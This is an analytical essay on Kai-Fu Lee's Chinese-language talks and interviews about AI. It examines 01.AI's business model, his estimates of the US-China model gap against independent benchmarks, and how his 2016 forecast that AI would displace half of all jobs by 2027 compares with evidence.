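# Kai-Fu Lee's Chinese-language talks and interviews on AI

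## Who Kai-Fu Lee is and where he speaks

Kai-Fu Lee (李开复) is a Taiwanese computer scientist, investor and author. He chairs the venture capital firm Sinovation Ventures (创新工场) and is chief executive of the AI company 01.AI (零一万物). He was born in Taipei in 1961, moved to the United States as a boy, and earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988. His doctoral project, Sphinx, transcribed continuous speech from any speaker, while most earlier systems needed pauses between words or training on a single voice. After some years at Apple and Silicon Graphics, he joined Microsoft, which sent him to Beijing in 1998 to found the laboratory that became Microsoft Research Asia. Many of the people who now lead Chinese AI work trained there. From 2005 to 2009 he ran Google's business in China.

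Lee founded Sinovation in September 2009, at first as an incubator offering young companies office space, legal help and introductions. Huxiu's (虎嗅) *李开复为零一万物讲新故事* (2026), a hostile column on a Chinese business news site, says that Lee recast the firm in 2016 as an investor with technical knowledge of AI, and that it managed about 15 billion yuan by 2019. In March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, he started 01.AI. English readers know him mainly for his book *AI Superpowers* (2018). In China he was famous long before that for his advice books for students, and people there still call him "Teacher Kai-Fu".

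### The vocabulary

A *base model* (基座模型) is a large, general-purpose model that a company trains from scratch, at great cost in chips and electricity. Other products run on top of it. Some base models are *open-weight*, which means the developer publishes the parameters, the billions of numbers set during training, so that anyone can download the model, run it on their own machines and adapt it. Lee and the Chinese press usually call these models "open source" (开源), although the developer often keeps the training data private.

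An *agent* (智能体) is given a goal, rather than a question like a chatbot, and plans and carries out the steps by itself. Lee explained how agents work in a May 2026 speech to executives, which Huanqiu (环球网) covered in *李开复给CEO划重点* (2026). He said that people use their tools by clicking buttons, while an agent acts by writing code, for instance to query a database or send a message. He therefore treats progress in AI coding as progress in agents generally. In a *multi-agent system* (多智能体), several agents divide the work.

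Lee calls the present period, in which one general model serves many tasks, "AI 2.0". In the "AI 1.0" period, companies such as SenseTime built systems for particular jobs and sold them to one large customer at a time.

### The talks

On 4 February 2026, the state broadcaster, China Media Group, released Lee's dialogue with Jiang Changjian (蒋昌建), a professor at Fudan University, to the general public in a Spring Festival programme on its mobile service. The Fudan centre where Jiang is deputy director posted an English version, Global AI Innovation Governance Center's *Jiang Changjian in Conversation with Kai-Fu Lee* (2026), taking the text from Lee's own WeChat account rather than from the broadcaster. Another Fudan institute published a second English version in March, Lee (2026), *Changjian JIANG in Conversation with Kaifu LEE*. Neither version is reliable for exact English wording, since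 even the titles differ, with 2026 as the "First Year" of multi-agent deployment in one and its "Year Zero" in the other.

Lee also met a university audience and the press in August, when he launched a new book, *The AI Future Is Here* (AI未来已来), at a forum of Peking University's National School of Development. The English account comes from Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026), via the university's website.

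Much of the rest was for potential customers. He gave the May speech at a conference held by the server maker xFusion (超聚变), and its title called multi-agent systems the technology a chief executive most needs to master. In September he told a national investment and trade fair that this was the best time for Chinese AI companies to go abroad, according to Guandian New Media's (观点新媒体) *李开复：现在是中国AI企业出海最好时机 AI应用不能只是摆盆景* (2026). He spoke at greater length in the business press. In June the Huxiu reporter Song (宋, 2026) published a long question-and-answer interview, *对话李开复*. In July, Entrepreneur magazine's (企业家杂志) *放弃热门通用大模型，李开复 65 岁二次创业，道出 AI 行业真相* (2026) carried an interview in which Yang Xiaolei, who heads an investment data company, got him to talk about his career and his failures. These two interviews are the most useful of the Chinese texts because the interviewers challenge him. Yang,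 for example, asked why he would start a company at all when he had so much reputation to lose.

Two interviews from late November have much less substance. Xinhuanet's (新华网) *新华访谈丨对话李开复* (2026) is a video made jointly with the state news agency's Zhejiang branch, a month after 01.AI agreed to move its headquarters to Hangzhou, the provincial capital. The producers introduce Lee as someone who has reached every turning point in technology early. A day later, Yi (易, 2026) reported for Cover News (封面新闻) in *李开复谈企业AI转型是“一把手工程”* from Neijiang, a city in Sichuan that is a customer of 01.AI, where Lee was speaking at the company's own conference. In the two-sentence written report, Lee says that converting a company to AI is a "CEO-led project" (一把手工程), which the chief executive must direct in person, and that whoever uses AI well first will win.

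Lee gave other interviews in English to Western media and then shared them with Chinese readers. Tencent News's (腾讯新闻) *彭博社专访李开复* retells in the third person what he said to Bloomberg in November 2025. In a note above the article, Lee recommends it and says that Chinese companies are "changing lanes to overtake". His early 2026 interview with the Financial Times appeared on his account at the Chinese portal NetEase. In November 2026 he spoke to Fortune, again in English, for an American audience.

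### One interview in two languages

The NetEase page, Financial Times' *金融时报对话李开复*, is unusually helpful because Lee's account published the Chinese text and the English original one after the other. The account described the Chinese as a translation, and most of it is, but in some places the wording differs systematically.

| Subject | English | Chinese, translated back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lee | "Taiwanese-American computer scientist" | "international AI expert" |
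| Clients that have not yet digitised | "we won't work with them" | 01.AI weighs costs against returns and advises them to lay the foundations first |
| Clients with no chief AI officer | 01.AI provides one | 01.AI can send engineers to work inside the client |
| China's technology giants | "tenacious, hungry, and monopolistic" | tenacious, with a desire for market dominance |
| AI adoption by Chinese businesses | will lag the United States | will lag "slightly" |
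| What Chinese developers have invented | "some inventions" | "a number of independent innovations" |
| OpenAI's story for investors | "somewhat credible" | "quite credible" |

Commercial motives explain several of these changes better than political ones do. A Chinese bank or mining company that reads the NetEase page is a possible customer, and it would not like to read that 01.AI turns away firms like it. Alibaba, one of the giants that Lee called monopolistic in English, is a main investor in 01.AI. The Chinese version also has an opening in Lee's voice that urges companies to work with AI specialists "like 01.AI", a longer account of Sinovation's successes, and a link at the end to try 01.AI's agents.

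The translation keeps much that a censor or publicist might have cut. Lee still allows that Chinese developers may have caught up through reverse engineering or distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, and he still puts the American lead at the time at perhaps twelve months. The translation also keeps his forecast that harm from AI will come from an American company, though the Chinese adds the word "first". In the last row of the table, the Chinese is more favorable to OpenAI than the English, contrary to the pattern in the other rows. The Chinese text is therefore a fair guide to his opinions but not to his tone, and where he spoke English, the English should be the authority on what he said.

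### What he sells

01.AI began by building base models. Its first, Yi-34B, topped a ranking of open models in November 2023. The company was soon valued at more than a billion dollars, and the Chinese press counted it among the "six little tigers" (六小虎) of large models. Lee then decided that winning that contest would cost more than he was willing to spend. According to Huxiu, 01.AI transferred most of its model-training and infrastructure staff to Alibaba early in 2025. A third of the desks were empty, and Lee has since ranked that year among the three darkest periods of his life.

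01.AI now customises other developers' models, including DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and GLM, for business customers and earns roughly half its revenue outside China, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee’s 01.AI secures Hangzhou state investment* (2026). In September 2026 it stopped offering models to outside programmers on its public platform. Lee holds up Palantir, the American company that sells data and decision software to governments and large firms, as an example. He told Song that a model on its own is like a very bright new graduate who knows nothing about the firm. 01.AI therefore starts by drawing up what Palantir calls an ontology, a map of who reports to whom, which data matter and who decides what, and its agents work from that map. Clients pay a strategy fee that covers 01.AI's costs, and the rest of the payment depends on results.

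Work for governments is a large part of the business. The Chinese projects Lee names are in Wuhan and Neijiang, where local authorities buy a platform for agents and 01.AI then helps spread it among companies in the area. Abroad, he offers "sovereign AI" (主权AI), systems that a country controls itself. He sits on Kazakhstan's council for AI development while his company helps build that country's systems. He says governments trust him because of his earlier years advising them. The business also includes private work, such as a joint venture with the Thai conglomerate CP Group that uses AI to raise chickens.

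Lee does much of 01.AI's selling. He told Song that he had met about a hundred chief executives one to one in a year, half of them outside China, and that 10 to 15 per cent of such approaches end in a sale. At a product launch on 9 July, someone asked what 01.AI would have left without him. Zhong (钟, 2026) reported in *零一万物发布会直击* that Lee said he was in excellent health, that his job was to make the first approach to customers, and that his staff won a growing share of orders on their own. Zhong gives no figure for that share.

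Song put orders for 2025 at about 500 million yuan and contracts counted for 2026 at 1.5 billion, a little over 200 million dollars, but in the same interview calls the 1.5 billion a target. In the July Huxiu column, Lee says that orders had already passed that sum in May, and that the goal for the year was 1.5 to 2 billion, with break-even if possible. At the end of October, Mao (毛, 2026), in *杭州国资入股李开复创办的零一万物*, still described 1.5 billion as the target. Either way, orders become revenue only as the work is done. Audited revenue for 2025 was 250 million yuan, about half the value of that year's orders. Huxiu's columnist compares this with SenseTime, which had many large customers but still lost 4.3 billion yuan on revenue of 3.8 billion in 2024, because every customer wanted something different and many paid late. Lee replies that AI has made customised work cheap, which may well be true,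 but only accounts from later years can show it.

Those accounts will soon matter to outside investors, because Lee plans to list 01.AI in 2027. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Kai-Fu Lee stopped building AI models and started selling enterprise data infrastructure* that the listing is planned for Hong Kong. On 28 October 2026, 01.AI signed an agreement to set up its headquarters in Hangzhou's Linping district, with state investors from the city and district putting in several hundred million yuan. Lee praised the city for producing a complete plan within a month. He also told Zhang (张, 2026), in *李开复的AI新战场，为何是杭州？*, that a company about to go public needs a city that understands and supports it.

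Most of his favourite themes are tied to these interests. He praises Chinese open-weight models, which his company builds on, and one of them, Qwen, is a shareholder's product. He tells chief executives that they must lead the conversion to AI themselves, and 01.AI wins its biggest contracts when they do. He told Zhang that within three years Silicon Valley's application companies would probably be worth more than its makers of base models, which is also the argument for buying 01.AI's shares. He could be right about all three, and he did stake his company on them, but his listeners in Neijiang and at the xFusion conference were hearing a sales pitch as well as a forecast.

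The same caution applies to what he says in English. Two weeks after the Hangzhou agreement, *‘Chinese companies are born to make money’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quoted him telling Americans that Chinese AI companies "are venture funded just like the American companies". The article also reported that investors with government ties had joined more than 140 Chinese AI deals in 2025. Lee's own company had also made such a deal by then.

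## The race between the United States and China

Lee's view of the race starts with what American and Chinese companies expect from artificial general intelligence (AGI, 通用人工智能), meaning AI that matches people across most mental work. He made the argument to Bloomberg and then, more fully, to the Financial Times.

### Winner-take-all and the study group

Lee says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI each expect AGI to come as a sudden jump, after which the first company to build it will crush every other, American or Chinese. A company that believes this should spend almost without limit, because $50 billion is a cheap stake in a business that may be worth $50 trillion. It should also guard its methods, because a rival who learned them could win. Lee calls the belief "winner-take-all" (赢家通吃) and likens each laboratory to a genius kid who is sure of winning the Nobel Prize. He does not think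 the companies are foolish. He told Bloomberg that OpenAI was earning about $12 billion a year and spending $40 billion, but that most of that money was buying future revenue.

Lee says people in China expect AI to improve steadily and the leader to keep changing. Coming first would therefore bring no permanent reward, and nobody wants to raise $500 billion for it and go bankrupt. Chinese developers also have owners who want a profit every quarter. Alibaba cannot lose $10 billion next quarter, he says, while OpenAI can. So Chinese developers publish their models, try out one another's, and perhaps even ask competitors how they trained theirs. Lee calls this a "study group" (共学小组) of smart students who may not be geniuses. Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu can subsidise the work because AI serves the shopping, search and social products that already earn them money. Lee thinks the Chinese approach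 is the more prudent bet for an investor, since the American one pays off hugely or not at all.

It is less clear how long the sharing will last. In English, Lee described the Chinese attitude as "let's share for now, and we'll see what happens". The Chinese translation renders this as building the road first and then seeing who runs fastest, which sounds much more settled. In the same answer, Lee said that one company might come out ahead and become the next great one, but he did not say whether it would keep publishing.

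Lee argues that following is easier than leading because the leader has already answered the hardest question, whether the thing can be done at all. He compares it to the Moon landing, which he says the second country will find much easier even if it never learns how the first one did it. Yao Shunyu (姚顺雨), a former OpenAI researcher now at Tencent, described a similar pattern at a Beijing summit in January 2026, translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026). Yao said that once someone has proved an idea, Chinese teams trust themselves to work it out within months, but few will take on a problem such as long-term memory, where nobody knows whether a solution exists. Lee passes over a weakness in his comparison, which is that no second country has put a person on the Moon more than half a century after the first landing. A country that knows something is possible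 still needs the equipment to do it, and in AI that means a very large number of chips.

Lee predicts from the same picture that China will lead in consumer applications and lag in business software. The Chinese internet giants develop AI to put it into applications, and he thinks they work harder and reinvent themselves more readily than the owners of Instagram or YouTube, whose products he finds boring. But Chinese companies dislike paying subscription fees. Yao agreed that selling to businesses in China is very hard, and added that the two markets also differ because most consumers barely notice the difference between a strong model and a slightly weaker one, while a business will pay extra for the best because its staff must otherwise look for the weaker model's mistakes. A country whose models are some months behind is therefore at little disadvantage with consumers but a large one with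 companies, which is a problem for 01.AI because its business customers get the trailing models.

The consumer forecast has been less accurate so far. Lee had told People's Daily that Chinese AI applications would join the world's best in 2025, and a year later he moved the breakthrough to 2026. In June 2026, Huxiu's *中美大模型2026年差距判断* (2026) still put ChatGPT far ahead among consumers worldwide. ByteDance's Doubao led inside China, with 155 million weekly users.

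### How far behind is China?

Lee has given a figure for the American lead in most of his interviews. The earliest interview in the table is People's Daily's *人民日报专访李开复* (2025), which 01.AI published on its site in both languages.

| Date | Interview | Lee's estimate of the American lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025 | People's Daily | A few months (Chinese text); around six months (English text) |
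| November 2025 | Bloomberg | Three to six months |
| Early 2026 | Financial Times | Three months when DeepSeek's model came out, perhaps 12 at the time of the interview, about six as a midpoint |
| November 2026 | Fortune | Six to 12 months |

Lee told Bloomberg that he had been giving the same figure for a year and a half and that it still held. Within months, Google's new Gemini had changed it to perhaps 12.

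Independent measurements of the gap are slightly higher than his midpoint. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index, found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and estimated that it was about eight months behind. The US government is not an ideal evaluator because it has an interest in the result, but CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and explained its method. It assigns each model *i* an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The model's chance of solving the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a probability. On CAISI's published scale, every 200 points triples the odds of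 solving a given task. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek's model scored 800, so the American model's odds are roughly twelve times as high.

Reports that give the gap as a percentage are far more favourable to China. In April, Caixin Global (2026) cited a figure of 2.7 per cent from Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 per cent for June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), and in October China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent. These figures depend heavily on the choice of test. In CAISI's results, DeepSeek's model scored 97 per cent on one mathematics contest and GPT-5.5 scored 100, because the contest was too easy to separate two strong models. On an unpublished test of rewriting software in another programming language, DeepSeek's model scored 44 per cent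 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. DeepSeek's own selection of tests had suggested a lag of about two months.

Something similar happened at the end of October 2026, when the testing firm Artificial Analysis moved to harder tasks, many of them unpublished. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, dropped from fourth place to twelfth, scoring 47 against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In his column *美国大模型为何再度领先？*, the Chinese AI entrepreneur Qi (祁, 2026) defends the new test as closer to real work, and I see no good reason to disagree.

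Lee's estimate of six to 12 months is therefore fair, and fairer than the three to six months he gave a year earlier. His expectation that the gap will keep fluctuating around a stable average is harder to defend. Qi suspects a lasting change, because American laboratories now use AI to speed up their own research and have made it harder for others to learn from their models. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, blames chip controls and a crackdown on distillation for a lag that may reach nine months, which is still within Lee's range. When the Financial Times asked Lee whether American secrecy was making it harder to learn, he explained why OpenAI keeps its models closed and then talked about the study group, but did not answer the question.

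The lead has changed hands among Chinese developers, but not between China and the United States. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American champions with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. By Epoch AI's index, however, every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American.

### Why he stopped training base models

Lee told Song that base models had become a war of resources that only a few companies would survive. He asked himself how much money 01.AI would have to raise to come first, and what its chances would then be, and did not like the answers. A popular consumer product would not solve the problem, because the big companies control the traffic. He told Bloomberg that no Chinese start-up was likely to raise even a tenth of what OpenAI could, that the giants also had more good people, and that a small company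 would do better to build applications on the giants' models. He admired the courage of the start-ups that still tried to compete with them.

Chinese start-ups have done better than Lee expected. DeepSeek's first funding round raised $7 billion (Fan and Li, 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*), more than the 4 billion that would be a tenth of the yearly spending Lee ascribed to OpenAI. Moonshot, which makes China's highest-ranked model, is also a start-up. DeepSeek is unusual, though, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng (梁文锋), is a hedge-fund billionaire who put up 40 per cent of the round himself, according to The Low Down, a newsletter that translated a leaked transcript of his meeting with investors. Liang has not confirmed the transcript. In it he agrees with Lee that China has far too many makers of base models, and he expects three or four to remain,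 none of them making windfall profits. Lee's reasoning was probably right for 01.AI but too strong as a rule for start-ups.

It is unclear whether Lee's theory of the race led him to this decision or came afterwards, but part of it is much older than 01.AI. In *AI Superpowers* (2018), he argued that progress in AI now depended less on invention than on hard work and data, and that China had plenty of both, as well as tough entrepreneurs and a helpful government. The part about execution has held up well. Chinese engineers learned to build good models cheaply, and CAISI found DeepSeek's model cheaper than the nearest American equivalent on five of seven tests.

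The book underrated invention. ChatGPT was a new invention, and Lee told People's Daily that it had left China about seven years behind. A gap that long would put Chinese laboratories before the 2017 invention of the transformer, the design all these models use, so he is unlikely to have measured it. China has also not turned out to be the Saudi Arabia of data, as Lee once called it. In the transcript, Liang says that China has no cost advantage in high-quality labelled data, and that half of DeepSeek's core researchers are labelling it.

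Lee founded a base-model company in 2023 despite his old belief in execution. In the People's Daily interview, he still presented 01.AI as a builder of first-rate models and named it beside DeepSeek. His remarks about the study group and his advice to start-ups come from interviews he gave after moving his training staff to Alibaba. His general preference for applications therefore came first and may have made it easier to retreat from training models, while his case against start-ups training models looks like a lesson from his own experience.

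### Do Chinese companies chase AGI?

Lee told Quiroz-Gutierrez that Americans misunderstand Chinese AI companies, which he said exist to make money: "It's not so much to win AGI or win the race." The founders of the best-known ones describe their aims differently. Tang Jie (唐杰) of Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, told the January summit, called AGI-Next, that AGI was worth investing in because it takes so long. Moonshot's Yang Zhilin (杨植麟) said there that giving up on AGI would mean giving up the upper limit of human civilisation, a line he credited to his own chatbot. Liang has told investors that AGI comes before profit, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Fan and Li report a similar pledge from a source other than the leaked transcript.

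Lee told Quiroz-Gutierrez that people once doubted that Pinduoduo, Meituan and ByteDance would ever make money, and that one should "never doubt Chinese ability to find a way". Liang partly supports him, saying in the transcript that DeepSeek is a company and has to survive. But a founder who needs revenue to reach AGI is still pursuing AGI, so Lee's description fits Tencent or Alibaba, which have existing businesses, much better than it fits the start-ups.

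Lee's narrower claim, that Chinese developers do not expect one winner to dominate, is better supported. Liang thinks AGI will arrive without any critical point, and that competing companies will differ only in time and cost. But he also calls the process non-linear, because AI will speed up AI research, and he wants each DeepSeek model to help build the next. If that works, a lead could grow by itself, and progress would look less like the steady climb Lee's argument assumes and more like the American account, in which one winner dominates.

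### Open models and the state

Lee thinks a second American misconception is that Beijing organised the turn to open-weight models to compete. He attributes the shift to the market. The 140-odd deals with government-linked investors are evidence against his view, as is the national AI investment fund's participation in DeepSeek's first funding round. President Xi has also called for AI hardware and software that China controls itself.

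However, the available evidence about who chose the companies' release policies supports Lee, and state investment in a company does not show who made that choice. Lin Junyang (林俊旸), who led the technical work on Alibaba's Qwen, recalled at the summit that his team published an early small model after a junior colleague pointed out that students could not afford to experiment on bigger ones. DeepSeek was publishing its models well before the national fund invested. In Leong (2026), *Mapping the China AI Ecosystem with Rui Ma*, Ma, who follows Chinese technology companies, also attributes the cheap models to brutal competition at home and not to an export plan. She says city governments provide services to start-ups and leave the market to pick winners. Liang complains in the transcript that "the government won't give me a single cent", which seems inconsistent with having a state fund among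 his shareholders, unless he meant grants.

Lee's claim that companies publish models for their own reasons is well supported, but he overstates the similarity when he says that they get their money just as American companies do.

Openness has helped Chinese models win users. They made up about 41 per cent of downloads in the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, according to Huxiu's June analysis. Tang was less convinced that openness was helping China catch up. He told the summit that publishing models made Chinese developers feel good, but that the best American models were closed and the gap "might still be widening".

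### Export controls

Washington restricts sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports Lee as saying that these controls shaped the Chinese strategy of building good models with fewer resources, but that it is a misconception to see them as the main reason for Chinese thrift. This is in some tension with how he explained China's "second path" in early 2025. He told People's Daily then that necessity is the mother of innovation, and that Chinese teams had between a third and a fiftieth of American resources and could not get the best chips. He did not mention a natural taste for economy there. The usual Western explanation, which the German broadcaster DW repeated in the summer of 2026, is close to Lee's earlier one.

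Lee could reply that chips are only part of the shortage. Even if Alibaba could buy every processor it wanted, it would still have to report a profit, and he has said that Chinese companies will not risk bankruptcy to be first. That is plausible for the giants but fits DeepSeek poorly, because Liang told investors that computing power was his biggest constraint and that he hoped to buy chips at a reasonable price so that he would not have to make them. Lin put American computing power at ten to a hundred times China's and said that serving customers used up most of what his team had. He thought scarcity had one benefit, because it forces engineers to fit their algorithms closely to their machines, which those with more resources have little reason to do. Asked for the chance that a Chinese company would lead the world in three to five years, he said 20 per cent and called that very optimistic.

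## Jobs and what people should do

Lee's best-known prediction about work is that AI would displace half of all jobs by 2027. He made it at least as early as December 2016, in a speech to Chinese entrepreneurs that the newspaper Global Times printed under his name as *李开复：人工智能领域，中国有优势* (Lee, 2016). "AI will replace half of the world's jobs in the next ten years", he said (未来十年世界一半的工作，都会被人工智能取代), especially those of assistants, translators and security guards. Counted from the speech, the ten years end in December 2026. As an example, he said that face recognition software that had learned from more than a hundred million faces was already twenty times as accurate as the human eye in some settings, and might replace even border guards.

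### Jobs that AI could do, or jobs actually lost?

At first, Lee plainly meant that people would lose their jobs. In the summer of 2017 he had a new Chinese book on AI. Its rule of thumb, according to Xing (2017) in *Shaping a smart world*, was that AI would replace the jobs that need less than five seconds of thought, about half of the total. Lee said this would inevitably put more people out of work. That November he gave the American channel CNBC the same ten-year deadline, according to Futurism's *Former Google China President Says AI Will Take Over Jobs*.

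In between, he wrote in a Washington Post column, *What Silicon Valley gets wrong about universal basic income*, that "roughly half of all jobs will disappear" within a decade. His firm's Chinese translation, which the technology site 36Kr carried as *李开复华盛顿邮报专栏* (2017), says instead that about half of jobs will no longer need human labour, which is closer to a statement about what machines can do. The firm's introduction also credited Oxford researchers with a ten-year forecast for nearly half of American jobs. Quartz, in a Chinese article on its interview with Lee that year, gave Oxford's figure as 47 per cent over several decades. It added that McKinsey had studied 830 occupations and expected only 5 per cent of them ever to become fully automatic. The estimates differ so much partly because most jobs combine several tasks, so machines can take over many tasks without eliminating many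 jobs.

Lee was more careful in *AI Superpowers*. SF Magazine's *A New AI Social Contract* quotes his prediction that within 15 years AI will "technically be able to replace" 40 to 50 per cent of American jobs. AI and Faith's summary of the book adds that he did not expect actual losses to be that high. He did expect more and more unemployed people to compete for fewer jobs, which would weaken the bargaining power of those still at work.

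Lee was not always careful in forecasting job losses. In IEEE Spectrum's *Former Head of Google China Foresees an AI Crisis*, he said that half of the world's jobs were "in danger" and that one could debate whether they would disappear in 15, 20 or 30 years, but that it was inevitable. In January 2019 alone he gave three versions of the forecast. *A.I. Expert Says Automation Could Replace 40% of Jobs in 15 Years* (Reisinger, 2019) reported that he had said on American television that robots would replace 40 per cent of the world's jobs. China Daily's *李开复:15年内,全球半数工作将被人工智能取代* (2019) reported his forecast as half within 15 years. In Time magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Is Powerful—And Misunderstood*, Lee (2019) wrote only that AI was "technically capable" of displacing hundreds of millions of jobs in about 15 years.

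The headline therefore covers two forecasts. In 2016 and 2017 Lee predicted that half of jobs would be lost by 2027, and in 2018 he predicted that nearly half of American jobs would be within AI's technical reach by about 2033. When Fortune's editor-in-chief asked him in March 2024 whether the 2027 deadline still held, he defended the first forecast. "It's actually uncannily accurate," he said, according to Ma (2024), in *Top VC Kai-Fu Lee says his prediction that AI will displace 50%*. The version in Fortune's Chinese edition, *李开复早年预测:到2027年人工智能将取代一半人类工作*, has the milder "very accurate". Lee argued that people had called him too aggressive until generative AI appeared and that now everyone believed in his pace, but this change in opinion is not evidence that anyone has lost a job.

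### The forecast at its deadline

Lee expected AI to eliminate jobs quickly. Once an AI system is running, he told IEEE Spectrum, a company pays only for the server, electricity and bandwidth, so its competitors have to automate too. Earlier technologies took a century or more to spread, which gave people time to invent new jobs, but he thought AI would allow about one generation. In *Tech Companies Should Stop Pretending A.I. Won't Destroy Jobs*, an essay from around the start of 2018, he considered the objections that AI might replace only parts of many jobs and that companies might move staff to other work. He replied that even if this were true, it would not stop the inevitable.

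The job losses Lee predicted have come slowly. Call centres are a good test, because in a 2017 New York Times article, which Huanqiu summarised for Chinese readers, he put customer service and telephone sales among the first jobs to go. In October 2026, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* that employment was 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries as chatbots spread, but it amounts to about a twentieth of the jobs in one of the most exposed occupations. In the Philippines, a centre of the industry, the trade association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to the Straits Times article *AI was supposed to kill this industry*.

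Most employers have not yet begun. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, from December 2026, cites US Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60 per cent of computing and publishing firms. An illustrative calculation shows how much this matters. Suppose that AI could do half of all jobs, that a quarter of firms used it, and that jobs of both kinds were spread evenly across firms. The share of jobs exposed would be

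0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125,

or 12.5 per cent, before asking whether any employer cut them. If employers then cut one exposed job in ten, total losses would be 1.25 per cent. The true exposure could be higher, if the firms that use AI are larger than average, or lower, since a firm counts as a user when a few employees consult a chatbot. For half of all jobs to disappear on these assumptions, every firm would have to use AI and dismiss every worker it could replace.

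Productivity figures are also evidence against the forecast. If machines had taken over half of all work in ten years while output stayed the same, output per hour would have doubled, which requires growth of about 7 per cent a year. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported 2.1 per cent for the year to the third quarter of 2026, at the low end of the range for the past two years. Chinese companies may be moving at a different speed, but no plausible difference would make a forecast about half of the world's jobs correct, and as a prediction of jobs lost by 2027 it was wrong by a wide margin.

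The technical forecast for 2033 looks more accurate, though mostly for office work. In 2018, the half of jobs Lee considered endangered included truck drivers, dishwashers, fruit pickers and assembly-line workers. He wrote at the time that he had told an Uber driver near MIT to expect self-driving cars to take his job in 15 to 20 years, and that a driver in China would have had about ten. By 2024 he expected white-collar jobs to go first, and in 2026 he recommended manual work as relatively safe. He and many others had the order largely backwards, because robots have improved much more slowly than language models.

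### What he tells chief executives

By 2026 Lee had shifted his predictions to business audiences from whole economies to individual companies. In his May speech to executives he said that AI would soon write more code than people do and would eventually write 99 per cent of it, though he gave no date for the 99 per cent. Huanqiu reported that he based the forecast on the falling cost of running models and on scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems on which he said AI was overtaking human engineers. The scores were weak evidence by then. OpenAI had said in February that the test was no longer useful, because some of the problems had appeared in models' training data and many of the checks rejected correct solutions.

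The forecast is quite likely to come true, at least at leading technology companies, but its implications for programmers are less clear. Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code but that about 88 per cent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A company could reach Lee's 99 per cent and still employ many engineers to decide what the code should do and take responsibility when it fails.

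Lee's forecast for middle managers is harsher. He told Song in June that management used to pass information through layers but will in future rely on agents that can see across the whole organisation, so "middle managers who only pass on information are no longer needed" (只会传递信息的中层不再需要了). 01.AI has organised itself around what he calls a DRI, a directly responsible individual, who takes charge of solving a problem with AI workers. He said one excellent DRI with several AI workers may already get more done than a traditional team, but he offered no measurement. The idea is plausible for work such as compiling reports. But managers also settle disputes, train new people and notice when a report is wrong, and Lee's remark covers only those who do none of this.

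At 01.AI, Lee uses an assistant called "Kaifu AI" (开复AI), which reviews meetings, identifies key people and flags employees who may leave. He expects every chief executive to have such an assistant eventually, and 01.AI hopes to supply them.

His tone with the public is gentler. In May he described agents to executives as "super employees" (超级员工) who are on duty around the clock, can be copied, and cost almost nothing extra to run. In early 2025 he had told readers of People's Daily that anxiety was normal and that they should turn it into self-improvement. He said that cars, computers and phones had all replaced some jobs, and new ones had come. He bet that AI, which had already created tens of millions of data-labelling jobs, would create ten times as many new jobs within five years.

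Strictly speaking, the two messages are compatible. Lee told Song that cutting a few assistants or ten customer-service staff does nothing for a company's competitiveness, and that he would rather sell growth. But the reassurance in People's Daily closely resembles an argument he used to attack. Around 2018 he called it dangerous to assume that AI would create new jobs as earlier technologies had, and "unbelievably selfish" of AI companies to refuse to acknowledge the problem. He now runs an AI company and makes that assumption himself. Even if he won his bet, there would be hundreds of millions of new jobs, far fewer than half the jobs in the world.

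### Four suggestions

Lee gave his fullest recent advice to ordinary people when he spoke to the press at Peking University in August 2026. Beijing Daily reported four suggestions.

Lee's first suggestion was to move towards fields with little or no data, because people cannot compete with AI where data is plentiful. His second was to choose open-ended work over closed work. A factory assembly line is closed because the same situations recur, while a plumber or an air-conditioning repairer works in a different building every day. Third, he said physical jobs still offer plenty of opportunities, because robots are far less capable than AI models. His last suggestion, which he called the most important, was to move towards human relationships. He said people will entrust their future, their safety or their children only to another person, and named nurses, teachers and tour guides as examples.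 He expected sales to large corporate customers to keep depending on relationships, and thought buyers of insurance and homes would still want to meet someone face to face for a long time to come.

The advice about data is the least reliable of the four, as Lee's own business shows. He told Song that the most important facts about a company used to exist only in people's heads, in meetings and in spreadsheets, and that 01.AI's map of the organisation captures them. Much of the work that looks safe for lack of data just hasn't been recorded yet, and companies like his are paid to record it. The advice on plumbing and other physical work is sounder but may not hold for a whole career. Lee says only that robots are not yet nearly as capable as models, which should reassure a 50-year-old repairer more than an 18-year-old apprentice.

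Relationships are a stronger defence, though they do not protect every job that involves talking to people. Lee told People's Daily that machines could handle 99 per cent of customer service and leave customers happier. Callers with a billing problem mostly want it fixed. Lee's case rests on people such as patients and parents, who may want human empathy. In 2024 he conceded to Fortune's audience that AI could fake empathy but said, without explaining the figure, that people would not accept the fake for at least 50 years.

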